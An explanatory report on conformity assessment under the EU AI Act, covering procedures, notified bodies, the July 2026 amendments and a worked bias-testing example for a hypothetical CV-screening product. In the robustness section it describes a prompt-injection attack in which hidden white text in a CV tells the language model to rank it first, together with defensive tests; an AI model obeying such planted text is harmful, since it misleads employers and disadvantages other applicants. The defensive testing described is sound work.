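# How conformity-assessment requirements for AI systems affect developers' safety practices

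## What is conformity assessment, and which AI systems need it?

Conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Many governments make it a condition of sale for goods that can injure people, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies the same condition to some AI systems. Before selling a program in the EU that ranks job applicants or identifies faces in a crowd, a company will have to show that the program meets legal requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

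The condition protects people only if it keeps unsafe systems off the market or leads developers to build, test and monitor their systems differently. There is little direct evidence on either point, because the duties for these systems do not apply until December 2027. Researchers have to rely mostly on evidence from industries that have followed similar rules for decades, from medical AI, and from AI rules already in force.

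### The EU method, step by step

The AI Act takes its method from EU product law, much of which follows a common template from 2008, the New Legislative Framework. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes this framework in detail. All four authors work at Germany's national accreditation body, so they know the system firsthand and have a professional interest in it.

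The method starts with a law that sets broad requirements. The AI Act, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure, because a figure that suits a tumour detector would not suit a program that marks exams.

Technical standards spell out the requirements in detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standardisation organisations to write these standards. A finished standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Following it is voluntary, but a company that does so gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities and assessors presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company that prefers its own technical solution must itself show that the solution meets the requirements. Where standards are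 missing, the Commission can issue "common specifications", which give the same presumption.

Someone then has to check the product. Under internal control, the company that makes it does the checking. Otherwise the company hires a notified body, an independent organisation, often a private firm, that a member state has designated for the task. The 2008 template contains eight procedures, or modules, lettered A to H, which differ mainly in how much an outsider does. The manufacturer does all the checking under Module A, while under Module H a notified body examines the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its written rules, roles and records for designing, testing, changing and monitoring what it makes. Jacobs and colleagues explain that most product laws pick from these modules, but the two EU regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests have their own procedures.

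After an AI system passes its assessment, the provider must still complete some steps before selling it. The AI Act defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. According to the guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, the provider draws up a machine-readable declaration of conformity for each system, keeps it for ten years, and affixes the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. Providers of most systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses must also register them in an EU database.

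Public authorities act mainly after a system is sold, through market surveillance. They can demand the provider's files, test the system, and order the provider to correct it or take it off the market. National authorities do most of this work. Under amendments of July 2026, however, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, alone supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose AI model (a model that can do many kinds of task), as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. According to the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the Office's officials may enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The Office can also order a company to give it access to an AI system, and can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

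Medicines, by contrast, need approval from a public regulator, which reviews the evidence before anyone may sell the drug. Most products under the EU method need no permission from a public authority, so a manufacturer's inadequate assessment may go unnoticed until there is an inspection or an accident.

### What the CE mark and accreditation mean

The CE mark is usually the manufacturer's own declaration that a product meets the EU rules that apply to it and may be sold across the European Economic Area, rather than a seal of quality or an official approval. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company that itself works as an outside assessor, stresses that the manufacturer affixes the mark on its own responsibility, even when a notified body has to verify the product.

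On a high-risk AI system, a notified body's identification number next to the CE mark shows that an outside organization took part in the assessment. If there is no number, the provider did the assessment itself. An employer who buys a CE-marked program for ranking applicants therefore knows that the provider claims conformity and is legally responsible for that claim, but not whether anyone else has tested the program. The mark still has some force, because a false signed declaration gives authorities specific grounds to act against the provider.

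Accreditation is a separate check on whether the assessor is competent. Each member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses private assessment bodies and continues to monitor them, but does not examine the AI systems they assess. The AI Act does not make accreditation compulsory. According to the copy of the Act on Springlex, an organisation applying to become a notified body submits an accreditation certificate if it has one, or other documents that prove its competence if it does not.

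Under *Article 43 conformity assessment*, a provider that needs a notified body may choose any of them and pays for the assessment, so even a competent assessor has a financial interest in keeping the provider as a client. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the Act particularly for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

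### Which AI systems count as high-risk

Only high-risk AI systems need conformity assessment under the Act. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requires disclosure for others, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. It leaves most of the rest alone. When the European Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. That estimate dates from about 2021, before chatbots came into mass use, so it is a better guide to what legislators had in mind than to today's market.

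A system can become high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of the use it is meant for.

The product route in Article 6(1) has two conditions, and both must hold. First, the AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. For example, software that checks X-ray images for tumours is a medical device in its own right, and EU law normally requires a notified body to assess devices of that kind. The second condition is harder to apply than it looks, because many product laws offer several procedures, each with different terms. Jacobs and colleagues knew of no complete overview of the products that meet this condition, and set out to compile one.

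Annex I has two sections, and a developer's obligations depend on which one lists the law covering its product. Section A now lists eleven laws, on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act's requirements apply directly to AI in these products, as part of the assessment that the product already undergoes. Section B covers cars, aircraft and several other kinds of transport, and since July 2026 it has also covered machinery. The Act's requirements apply to AI in those products only indirectly, once the EU writes matching requirements into the sector's rules. Until then, the developer of a braking system for cars, for example, has no AI Act assessment to pass.

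The listed-use route is in Article 6(2), which refers to a list in Annex III. The list has eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment
5. access to essential public and private services, such as benefits and credit
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the Act names particular uses, and operating in the area does not by itself make a system high-risk. Classification depends on the use rather than the technology, so if a developer built a spelling checker and a program for ranking job applicants on the same language model, only the ranking program would need an assessment. Many of the dangers on this list, such as discrimination or an unfair refusal of a loan, are ones that product safety law did not deal with before, so it is less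 obvious what a test for them should measure.

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exception covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work. A program that finds duplicate job applications would probably qualify, but one that scores the applicants would not. The exception never applies to systems that profile people.

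The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in the EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration entry but still require one. Whether a system avoids assessment therefore depends initially on the developer's own judgement of how much the system affects a decision.

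### Who does the checking

Article 43 assigns a procedure to each group of systems. The table follows the account by Jacobs and colleagues, with the third column for regulated products updated from the text on EUR-Lex.

| AI system | Who assesses it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses in Annex III, points 2 to 8 | The provider, through internal control | No notified body takes part |
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1), where the provider applies harmonised standards or common specifications in full | The provider or a notified body | The provider chooses |
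| Biometric systems in all other cases | A notified body | It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product law prescribes | The assessor also covers the AI Act's requirements and the provider's quality management system |
| Products under Annex I, Section B | Nobody under the AI Act | The sector's own rules apply |

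In seven of the eight listed areas, then, nobody outside the company has to examine the system before it goes on sale. Any effect of the assessment duty on what developers of hiring, exam-marking or credit-scoring software do will have to come from the work of self-assessment, the prospect of a later inspection, or questions from customers.

Biometrics is the only listed area where the Act may require an outside assessor (a notified body). A provider cannot self-assess if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, if it has applied a standard only in part, or if it has not used the common specifications available. It also cannot self-assess against any part of a standard that the Commission has published with a restriction. Standards for the AI Act are late, and until either standards or common specifications are available, every provider of a high-risk biometric system needs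 a notified body. If the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body and the provider cannot choose a private one, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets out.

A regulated product in Section A is high-risk only if its own law requires an outside assessment, but some product laws waive that assessment for manufacturers who follow harmonised standards. Where the product law offers self-assessment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets the manufacturer keep using it after adding a high-risk AI system, provided that the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. A high-risk system in a regulated product can therefore reach the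 market with no outside check. If a system is covered by both a Section A product law and Annex III, the provider follows the product law's procedure.

Borrowing these procedures means manufacturers don't need to have the same product assessed twice. However, Jacobs and colleagues doubt that procedures written for other kinds of products always suit AI.

### What changed in July 2026

Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act before its duties for high-risk AI systems began to apply. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, signed it on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Guides published before then give an outdated timetable.

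For systems with a listed use, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In the recitals, the European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had first proposed that the rules start to apply some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a fixed date as the latest possible start. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished.

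The Omnibus also clarified how the rules apply to older systems. The rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The date applies to the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date may keep selling the same model without an assessment as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, and their providers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

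A company that releases a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 could sell that version to private employers for years without an assessment. This gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline, and possibly a reason to put off redesigning a system afterwards, even where the new design would be safer. It is hard to say how strong this incentive will be. Software companies revise their products often, and many will probably lose the exemption fairly soon through ordinary development.

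The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. AI in industrial robots and other machines will therefore fall under the EU's machinery regulation, and the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028, and these must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. The level of protection formally stays the same, but in practice it will depend on what the Commission writes. The Omnibus also lets the Commission lift individual AI Act requirements for products in Section A if a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

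The last change concerns the term "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product can be high-risk. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control unrelated to safety does not count. In a lift, a system that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but one that sends cars to the busiest floors to cut waiting times would not. This narrows the definition, though perhaps less than the exclusions suggest, because a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider built it for. A related clause excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference that poses no danger to health.

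### How many notified bodies are there?

The supply of third-party assessors is uncertain. An organisation that wants to assess AI systems applies to the notifying authority of its member state. If the authority is satisfied, it designates the organisation as a notified body and informs the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then gives the body an identification number and adds it to a public list, according to the European Commission's *Article 35* summary.

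An assessor's designation covers only certain types of AI system, identified by codes that the Omnibus introduced. One group of codes corresponds to the product laws in Section A. Another covers biometric systems for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. A third describes the underlying technology, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies, including AI agents. An assessor with experience of image recognition therefore cannot assess a language model unless its designation covers that type of system too.

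Two companies have announced progress towards this status. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a German testing and certification company, reported that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for all three kinds of biometric system, and described itself as the first organisation with such an accreditation. Two weeks later BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three kinds. A company gains the power to carry out the mandatory assessments when a member state designates it. Neither company mentioned a designation in its announcement, though both presented their accreditation as permission to carry out assessments under the Act. In *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*, which describes its service for biometric systems, BSI also calls itself an accredited certification body rather than a notified body.

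These announcements therefore confirm two accreditations but don't show how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act. The Commission's list is the authoritative source for that number. Designation appears to have gone slowly. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, it named delays in designating assessment bodies as one of the problems that put the original timetable at risk. In *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement from before the Omnibus became law, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might not start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the medical AI systems that need it by August 2028, and Team-NB predicted bottlenecks. Its members have an interest in lighter procedures for themselves,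 but the schedule they describe is tight even allowing for that.

The Omnibus contains a stopgap for regulated products. Bodies already designated under a product law in Section A may assess high-risk AI in those products without a separate AI Act designation, if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for the AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it runs out about half a year before the rules for these products begin to apply. Manufacturers who want to use it will have to get their assessments done early. The stopgap does not help providers of biometric systems that are not part of a regulated product, who are the ones that need a notified body from December 2027.

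### Documents, working practices and harm

An assessment requirement can have effects at three levels, and evidence of an effect at one level is little evidence of effects at the others. The program for ranking job applicants can again illustrate these levels.

The most visible effects of conformity assessment are in documents. To pass, the provider must produce technical documentation that explains how it built and tested the system and why the system meets the requirements. It will probably also write new procedures and put someone in charge of compliance. Researchers can count these changes fairly easily and should expect to find them, since the law demands them. Some companies may create the documents and roles that a rule asks for without changing the underlying work, which is called symbolic compliance.

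Working practices are what engineers and managers do. The provider might start comparing the program's error rates for men and women before every release, hold back a version that does badly, or drop a feature that it cannot make reliable. Outsiders seldom see these decisions, so studies have to rely on interviews, surveys and internal records, and the people who answer often have reasons to present their company well.

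Harm in use is the level that matters to the people the system affects. Evidence at this level would be fewer qualified applicants rejected by mistake or, for AI in medical devices, fewer injured patients. This evidence is the hardest to get, because someone has to record the harm and then estimate how much would have occurred without the rule, in a period when the technology was changing quickly. Developers' practices may also improve without reducing harm, if they test diligently for the wrong problem. And harm may fall even though no developer has changed its methods, because the makers of the worst systems could not pass the assessment and left the market.

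## What does a developer have to do to pass?

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, run a quality management system under Article 17, and carry out the conformity assessment. Some of these duties require technical work that a team might otherwise skip, such as testing for discrimination, but a team can meet others largely by writing down what it already does.

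A hypothetical firm has 20 employees and one product, which reads CVs and selects the applicants a recruiter should look at first. The firm built it by further training another company's language model on old job applications and employers' decisions about whom to interview. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, and the firm would assess its product through internal control. The firm's figures below are also invented.

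### Risk management

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the firm's engineers to look for problems in advance. Without the rule, they would probably test whether the program finds good candidates and fix other faults when customers complained. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must estimate how serious they are, both in the intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then take measures against them. This process continues for as long as the system is in use, and the provider must update it with what it learns after the sale.

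The firm's list might include rejecting qualified women more often than qualified men and misreading CVs with an unusual layout. It should also include a likely misuse. The firm means the program to set the order in which recruiters read applications, but a busy employer may reject everyone the program does not select.

The Act also ranks the possible remedies. The provider must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It then uses controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and gives information and training to the deployer (the Act's word for an organisation that uses the system). A warning in the manual is therefore not enough if the provider could have fixed the model.

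Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It gives no figure, and under internal control the firm makes the judgement. However, the firm must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand.

For discrimination, the firm chooses a metric called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

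A ratio of 1 means that the program selects both groups at the same rate. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted 0.80 as a rule of thumb, treating a lower ratio in hiring as a sign of possible discrimination. The AI Act has no such threshold, and the US figure has no legal force in the EU. The firm can use 0.80, but has to justify that choice itself.

Suppose the firm adopts a threshold of 0.80 and, to account for chance, requires the whole 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the test sample) to lie above it. The firm records this rule before running the test, because a team that picks its threshold after seeing the result can always pass.

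### Data governance

Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting in which customers will use the system, so applications for office jobs may be a poor basis for a program that warehouses will use too. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps. A team under no obligation might instead take whatever old job applications its customers supplied, clean them up and measure overall accuracy.

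The developer must also state what the data are supposed to measure. By training its program on employers' past decisions, the firm assumed that the people those employers interviewed were the qualified ones. Writing that assumption down might lead someone to question it.

The firm tests the program on 5,000 men and 5,000 women. Experienced recruiters have read the same applicants' CVs with the names removed and judged 32% of the men and 29% of the women to be qualified. The program selects 30% of the men and 21% of the women, so it fails with an impact ratio of 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70 (confidence interval about 0.65 to 0.75). It also rejects 40% of the qualified women, compared with 20% of the qualified men.

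The team then finds the cause. The program had learned to turn down applicants with career breaks, as past employers often had, and more women than men had taken such breaks. The team removes the examples in which a break was the likely reason for rejection, stops the program from using breaks, and retrains it. The new version selects 28% of the men and 25% of the women, a ratio of 0.89 with an interval of about 0.84 to 0.95. It passes the firm's own rule, and its agreement with the recruiters rises from 87% to 90%.

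| Result on 10,000 test applicants | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 30% | 28% |
| Women selected | 21% | 25% |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Qualified men rejected | 20% | 22% |
| Qualified women rejected | 40% | 24% |

The firm still has to defend the remaining gap. It can point out that the recruiters' judgements give a ratio of 0.91 (29 ÷ 32), so the program now differs little from them. A critic could reply that the recruiters may be biased too, and that a few more qualified men now lose out. The Act has no rule that settles this argument.

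The test also shows that the firm has too little data on older applicants. Only 200 of the applicants are over 60, and the program selects 44 of them. Their ratio is 0.83, but the interval runs from about 0.64 to 1.08, so the program could be discriminating seriously or not at all. Article 10 requires the firm to work out how to close data gaps that prevent compliance, which here means finding more applications from older people.

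Testing for some other kinds of bias is legally harder because EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health, though not sex or age. The AI Act allows an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this exception into a new Article 4a. The firm may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, pass the data to nobody else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The exception already applies, so developers can begin these tests before the high-risk duties take effect.

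### Technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to complete its technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date, but in many small companies the history of a product is scattered across chat messages, code comments and people's memories.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the file. The provider must describe the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, where the data came from and how people labelled them. It must explain any trade-offs it made to comply, such as the small rise in rejected qualified men. It must also give the expected accuracy, overall and for the groups on whom the system will be used, and explain why the chosen metrics suit the system.

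Annex IV also requires test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. On a plain reading, the report with the ratio of 0.70 belongs in the file along with the later one. An inspector could then see that the first version failed and check how the team responded.

Much of this work is documentation. But a team cannot report accuracy for women and men separately unless someone has measured it, so the documentation duty can force the team to run a test it had not planned. The effect is weaker where the wording gives developers discretion, and Annex IV requires each item on its list only "as applicable" to the system.

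The firm also needs information it lacks, because another company built the language model. Under the amended Article 25, the firm and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. It is unclear how much a 20-person firm could obtain from a large model developer.

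Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the European Commission has to produce. Notified bodies must accept this form, according to the Commission's *Article 11* page.

### Logging

Most online software already records errors and traffic, but a team might not record which version of the model scored each applicant. Without that record, it may be unable to investigate a complaint.

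Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system may present a risk, monitor it after the sale, and notice substantial modifications. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a CV program has to decide which events are relevant.

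The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guidance suggests logging inputs, outputs, times and changes made by users, and defining who may see the logs. The firm might record the model version, the score, the time and whether the recruiter overruled the program. This takes a little engineering.

The firm must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless another law says otherwise. An applicant who complains a year later may find them deleted. If the employer runs the program on its own servers, the firm may have no logs.

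### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to give deployers instructions that disclose the system's weaknesses. The instructions must state the accuracy that the deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect it, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. They must also describe foreseeable risks, including those from misuse.

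The firm's instructions would therefore report the program's 90% agreement with recruiters and warn that the firm has barely tested it on applicants over 60. The Act requires the instructions to give performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and a reluctant provider might use that wording to justify leaving out the impact ratio. That omission would matter to employers, who receive the instructions but have no general right under the Act to see the technical documentation.

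Writing instructions takes little new technical work once the tests exist, but human oversight can require a redesign. The quickest interface to build is a ranked list with a button that rejects everyone below a cutoff, but Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation.

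The firm could remove the button, show which parts of a CV affected the ranking, and mix some low-ranked applicants into the recruiter's list. It could then run a trial with deliberately wrong rankings and count how many the recruiters correct. Article 14 does not explicitly mention such a trial, but without one the firm would know that recruiters can overrule the program but not whether they do. Much also depends on the employer, since a recruiter with two minutes per vacancy will probably follow the ranking however the screen is designed.

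### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires robustness, cybersecurity and consistent performance throughout the system's life, as well as appropriate accuracy. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may later give developers more help with choosing figures.

Robustness means that the program copes with errors, so the firm should test it on scanned pages, missing dates and several languages as well as on tidy CVs. On security, Osborne Clarke's text lists attacks specific to AI, including tampering with the training data or with a pre-trained model, and inputs designed to make the model fail. An applicant could try the last of these by adding white text on a white background that instructs the language model to rank the CV first. The firm can add such text to several hundred test CVs and count how many rise in the ranking.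 It can also strip out invisible text before the model reads a CV.

If a system keeps learning after it is sold, the provider must also eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. For example, if the program learned from recruiters' choices, it would mostly receive their judgments of people it had already ranked highly, which could reinforce its mistakes.

These technical tasks are new to most teams, although some of the security work may count toward two laws. If a system is covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which governs the security of digital products, and meets that act's essential requirements, it also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them.

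### The quality management system

So far the firm has tested one version of one product. Article 17 is about whether it will test the next version as well, even if a customer is waiting and the engineer who ran the bias test has left.

The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists thirteen elements that the provider must cover in written policies, procedures and instructions. They include design control, data management, record-keeping, reporting of serious incidents, and a framework that sets out who is responsible for what. The provider must also specify which tests it carries out before, during and after development, and how often. The quality-management standard EN 18286 covers these elements in more detail, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a non-binding *Quality management system guideline*.

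A start-up without such a system might release a new version whenever the lead engineer thought it was ready. The invented firm writes a rule that nobody may release a version until it has passed the bias test and a named manager has signed the report. The rule takes an afternoon to write, but its effect depends on whether the manager would hold back a release. Article 17 does not require the manager to be independent of the sales or development teams.

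The system has to be proportionate to the size of the organisation. The July 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies comply with some elements in a simplified way if they have no partner or linked enterprises. Before then, only microenterprises had this option. The Commission must issue guidelines on which elements qualify, and the simplification must not lower the level of protection.

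### Which duties need new technical work?

The table sorts the duties for the invented firm. A company that already tests for bias would have less new work. The assessor in the last column could be the firm's own staff, an inspector from a market surveillance authority or, for other kinds of system, a notified body.

| Duty | Kind of work | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Mostly writing down, plus new tests | A dated list of risks and measures, with thresholds that predate the tests |
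| Data governance (Article 10) | New technical work | The origin of the data, bias results by group, and known gaps |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Writing down | A complete file that matches the version on sale |
| Logging (Article 12) | Some new technical work | Logs that link an applicant's ranking to a model version |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Writing down | Figures that agree with the test reports |
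| Human oversight (Article 14) | New design work | An assessment of the oversight measures, ideally with trial results |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | New technical work | Results for damaged and manipulated CVs as well as tidy ones |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Mostly writing down, plus new roles | Procedures, and evidence that staff followed them for a real release |
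| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | New technical work | A plan, and data from actual customers |

Developers' estimates of what all this costs differ. The written duties are the easiest to satisfy on paper alone. To check whether a firm works as it claims, an assessor should pick one release and compare the test report, the logs and the manager's signature.

### The internal check and what follows

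When the work is done, the provider assesses its own compliance. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* consists of three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It then verifies that the design and development process, and the monitoring after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

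The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns the requirements into questions for such a check, such as whether the provider used high-quality datasets for training, validation and testing. A firm can easily answer yes to a question like that. Annex VI does not require the firm to run the program again, or to assign the check to someone who did not build the program. The same engineer could choose the threshold, run the test, write the report and then confirm that it is satisfactory.

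If the result is positive, the firm has only the clerical steps of declaration, CE marking and registration left. It must keep the declaration, the technical documentation and the quality management documents for ten years.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who verifies that the declaration and documentation exist and that the provider has carried out the right procedure. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations must end the arrangement and tell the authorities why. Importers must make similar checks. Neither representatives nor importers have to test the system, so they are more likely to notice missing documents than bias in the system.

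Article 72 requires developers to have a system for monitoring their AI systems after sale, based on a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses apply.

Without this duty, the firm might hear about problems only from customers who complain, and an employer may never notice that a program rejects too many women. Suppose the program selects 25% of the men and 18% of the women who apply to a warehouse company, a ratio of 0.72. The firm can discover this only if the company records applicants' sex and shares the figures, so the firm should agree on data sharing in the sales contract.

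A provider that has reason to believe its system does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers where applicable. If the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. Retraining the system may fix the problem, but some changes after approval require a new assessment.

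### What a notified body would examine

If the firm had built a face-recognition system and not applied harmonised standards in full, it would have to use a notified body and follow the procedure in Annex VII. Jacobs and colleagues note that this procedure largely mirrors Module H1 of the EU's 2008 template, a variant of the module in which an outsider examines the manufacturer's quality management system. The requirements in Articles 9 to 15 would stay nearly the same, but the firm would have to convince an outsider that it had met them.

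The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes powers that go well beyond reading the file:

- **Data:** Where relevant to its task, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, including by remote connection.
- **Tests:** It may demand further evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
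- **Model:** It can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.
- **Premises:** The provider must let it visit the places where design, development and testing happen. It also carries out periodic audits and may test certified systems again during them.

If the notified body is not satisfied, it must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The provider must also declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which prevents it from applying to several at once and choosing the most lenient.

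These powers would expose weaknesses in the CV program that the internal check can miss. The firm measured its improved ratio on the same 10,000 applicants whose results had revealed the problem, so the changes may suit those applicants better than others. A notified body could ask for a fresh sample, demand a larger test for people over 60, or submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break and compare the rankings.

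A notified body would have no official threshold either. One body might accept 0.89, while another could reasonably ask why the firm tolerates any gap. An outside assessment makes it harder to pass with a weak test or a convenient justification, but it does not by itself create a common standard of fairness.

Most of these powers also apply when a notified body assesses a regulated product that contains high-risk AI, such as a medical device. The July 2026 amendments added the quality management system examination, site visits and periodic audits to the requirements for these assessments.

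## Why would a condition on market access change what developers do?

Testing for bias, redesigning a screen and keeping logs all cost money, and a developer that skips some of this work may still get its system onto the market. Economists have mostly treated the decision whether to comply as a calculation about getting caught, while sociologists have studied how symbolic compliance arises.

### When skipping a safety task pays

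In the simplest model, a developer weighs a certain saving against an uncertain loss. Let s be the cost it saves by skipping a safety task, q the chance that an assessment or a later inspection catches the gap, and V the value of the sales it would then lose. The developer skips the task if

s > q × V

Suppose collecting more applications from people over 60 and running a trial with recruiters would cost the firm with the CV program €200,000, and losing the right to sell would cost it €5 million. The saving from skipping both steps equals the expected loss when q is 200,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 4%.

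| Chance of detection (q) | Expected loss from skipping (q × V) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | €100,000 | Skip the task |
| 4% | €200,000 | No difference |
| 10% | €500,000 | Do the task |

At 2%, the threat of losing the market is only enough to make a developer complete tasks that cost less than €100,000. The developer would probably write the documents and skip the expensive trial.

Internal control tends to lower q, because the only person who checks before the sale works for the company and may already know about the gap. Detection then depends on inspectors, customers and complaints. If authorities inspected 5% of such systems and found the gap in 40% of inspections, q would be 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. A notified body examines every system it certifies, so q would be 10% even if it found only one gap in ten. However, Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, expected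 private auditors to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors.

When an assessor finds a gap before the sale, the developer also usually faces a delay rather than losing the whole market. Suppose the firm can close the gap for the same €200,000 and reapply, but loses €500,000 in sales during the delay. Getting caught then costs €700,000, and the break-even q rises to 200,000 ÷ 700,000, or about 29%. A notified body that notices one gap in ten would no longer deter the firm. An inspector who finds the gap after the sale can order a withdrawal, so internal control may combine a low q with a high V.

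Fines add to V, but raising them beyond a certain level brings little extra compliance. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) found this in a model of audits that check whether operators remove data from their AI models on request. In the simple model, one reason is that a developer that already does the task has nothing left to change.

An assessment can also work by keeping bad systems off the market. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that providers of such systems stay away only if they cannot expect to earn back the cost of entry. Testing on a limited sample makes this harder, because a bad system sometimes passes by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing and would then earn €5 million, an application is worth €250,000 on average, so a €100,000 fee will not deter the provider.

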